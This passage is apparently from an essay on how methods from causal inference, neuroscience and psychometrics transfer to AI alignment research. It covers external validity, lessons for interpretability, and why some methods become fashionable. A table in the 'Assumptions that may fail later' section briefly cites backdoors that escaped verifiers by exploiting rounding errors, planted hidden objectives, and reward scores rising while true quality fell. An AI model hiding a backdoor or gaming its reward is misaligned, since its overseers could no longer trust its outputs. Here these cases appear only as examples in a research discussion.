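Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers can apply the result of an experiment on one population to another, where they can only observe. Suppose a treatment cures 60% of young patients and 30% of old ones. In a city where half the patients are young, it cures 45%. If the only relevant difference in a second city is that 20% of patients are young, it should cure 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36% there. In symbols,

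P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here do(x) means that an experimenter gives the treatment, y is a cure, z is the age group, and the star marks the new city.

The correct adjustment depends on where the populations differ. Suppose the researchers recorded grey hair instead of age, and patients in the second city are the same ages but more of them dye their hair. Reweighting by grey hair would give the wrong answer, because the original 45% still applies. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a causal diagram and mark every variable whose mechanism differs between the populations. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the exact condition for an effect to carry over, which is that the rules for rewriting causal formulas can turn it into an expression where the markers appear only in quantities that need no experiment.

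Pearl and Bareinboim's mathematics applies to findings, whereas most of the borrowings in alignment are methods. It explains why findings about people need fresh evidence before anyone applies them to language models, since a diagram comparing the two would have to mark possible differences almost everywhere. The failure of personality scores to predict models' behaviour fits this. Holmström and Milgrom's warning about teachers paid by test scores fits less well, because it carried over to reward models although nobody could have drawn the diagram. However, only the direction of the effect carried over, which is much less than the exact probabilities that Pearl and Bareinboim want to preserve.

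### Is interpretability repeating the history of neuroscience?

According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), neuroscience partly inspired both the search for circuits in networks and the study of their overall patterns of activation. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that interpretability researchers now face problems that neuroscientists have spent decades on. One is treating the location of a computation as an explanation of it. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits help process speech, but they understood the parts better only after proposing steps the computation might involve.

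Hu and colleagues make a similar argument. They say that researchers should always ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it, and they add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses. Researchers can read an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people classify the object.
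3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area in mice, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides it did not. Each side could apparently restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same across models and conditions, then reconsider the original choice. A circuit can keep the same algorithm during training while different components take over the work.

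If these principles are right, borrowed tools should mislead people who skip one of the steps. Quirke's finding fits this prediction, because the attention heads were necessary for a task but did not carry the instruction to perform it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of how models recall facts might have made editing more predictable, though nobody has shown this. The principles don't explain why sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, since that test did not depend on explaining a mechanism.

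Neuroscience may also have fewer proven rules to offer than this argument implies. Lindsay wrote that there is little empirical evidence that neuroscientists' own tools find what they are looking for. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a researcher's report on the field's Cosyne conference, notes that people still debate how to compare two sets of neural signals.

The main objection is that neural networks allow experiments that brains do not. Chris Olah lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, read the strength of every connection and change any part of the network. Image networks also reuse the same neuron at many positions, so the early visual layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the human primary visual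 cortex. Researchers can also all study the same network, whereas each brain is different and eventually dies.

Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their microprocessor, and standard methods still misled them. Access is therefore not enough to prevent mistakes, but it makes them easier to correct. Cammarata, for example, could return to InceptionV1 years later and correct his earlier account of its neurons, while a neuroscientist could not have gone back to the same unchanged brain.

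### Assumptions that may fail later

All these checks concern models that researchers can already test. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, asks which habits of ordinary science might fail with much more powerful AI systems. He lists six assumptions, and most have already caused milder trouble in work on current systems:

| Assumption | Related problem so far |
|---|---|
| The pressures on a system have known limits | Nobody can limit how people might react to a chatbot's text, as engineers can limit the load on a power grid |
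| Researchers can study the thing itself | Audits for hidden objectives used a problem planted on purpose |
| They can fail safely and try again | Little in these experiments, where failures did no lasting harm |
| Present behaviour is a good guide to the future | Heavy optimisation raised reward scores while the true quality fell |
| They can study the system in isolation | Backdoors that relied on rounding errors escaped verifiers that assumed exact arithmetic |
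| Interventions have straightforward effects | Other attention heads took over when researchers disabled the name movers |

The assumption about safe failure matters most for interpreting the record. RLHF and debate both improved through failed attempts followed by better ones. Shimi is concerned with systems whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, so success under present conditions is weak evidence against him. However, researchers' access to the problem has improved since 2022, because the real incidents that Lindsey cites give them something closer to it to study.

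### People, money and fashion

Methods also spread because researchers change fields. The Cosyne report describes researchers interested in intelligence in general moving to AI, which has far more funding, while those who want to understand brains and animals mostly stay in neuroscience. At the 2026 conference, Olah urged neuroscientists to help explain language models. The talk was not especially popular, and an openly hostile question drew applause. The Transmitter's *Trading places* also describes AI's influence on neuroscience, where researchers now rank models on leaderboards by how well they predict brain recordings.

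Some funders deliberately recruit from other disciplines, including the UK AI Security Institute, through its Alignment Project, and the organisers of the PIBBSS fellowship. Nora Ammann's *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research* shows how much chance can affect the choice of fields. It suggests fields from evolutionary biology to management theory, and she says it is "skewed by domains I happened to have come across". She also thinks political theory will be hard to use until someone formalises more of it.

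Her remark fits Humphreys's observation that abstract structures move between fields much more easily than experimental skill does. A newcomer can copy an equation quickly, which may be why most of the prominent borrowings came with equations, but this ease gives no reason to expect the borrowings to work.

Vilas and colleagues warn that available tools can determine which questions researchers ask, and that studies often begin with small networks because these are easy to interpret. A tool that produces readable results from almost any network also makes papers easier to write. This is a plausible reason why the use of sparse autoencoders grew faster than the evidence for them, although nobody has measured its effect.

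### How to tell fit from fashion

Comparing methods from the same home field holds some of the social causes roughly constant. Personality questionnaires and item response theory both came from psychometrics, but item response theory, which required less of the test-taker, worked better. Formal verification used much the same mathematics on ordinary programs and on language models, but succeeded only on ordinary programs. Prestige and funding do not easily explain these differences. Google DeepMind also gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after weak results, which shows that at least one laboratory has moved away from a fashionable method because of evidence.

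But anyone who already knows that a method failed can usually find an assumption to blame. In a fairer test, experts from the field the method came from would list its assumptions, check them on a network and predict the result before anyone runs the main experiment. Other researchers would record how many people, papers and grants the method attracted. If fit matters most, the experts' predictions should hold for obscure methods as well as popular ones. If social causes matter most, a method's reputation should rise with those numbers even when its results are poor.

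Funders could help by choosing at random among proposals of similar quality from different disciplines, and by requiring the winners to publish their failures. If failures go unpublished, a discipline with many researchers working on alignment will appear to have better methods because it had more chances to succeed.
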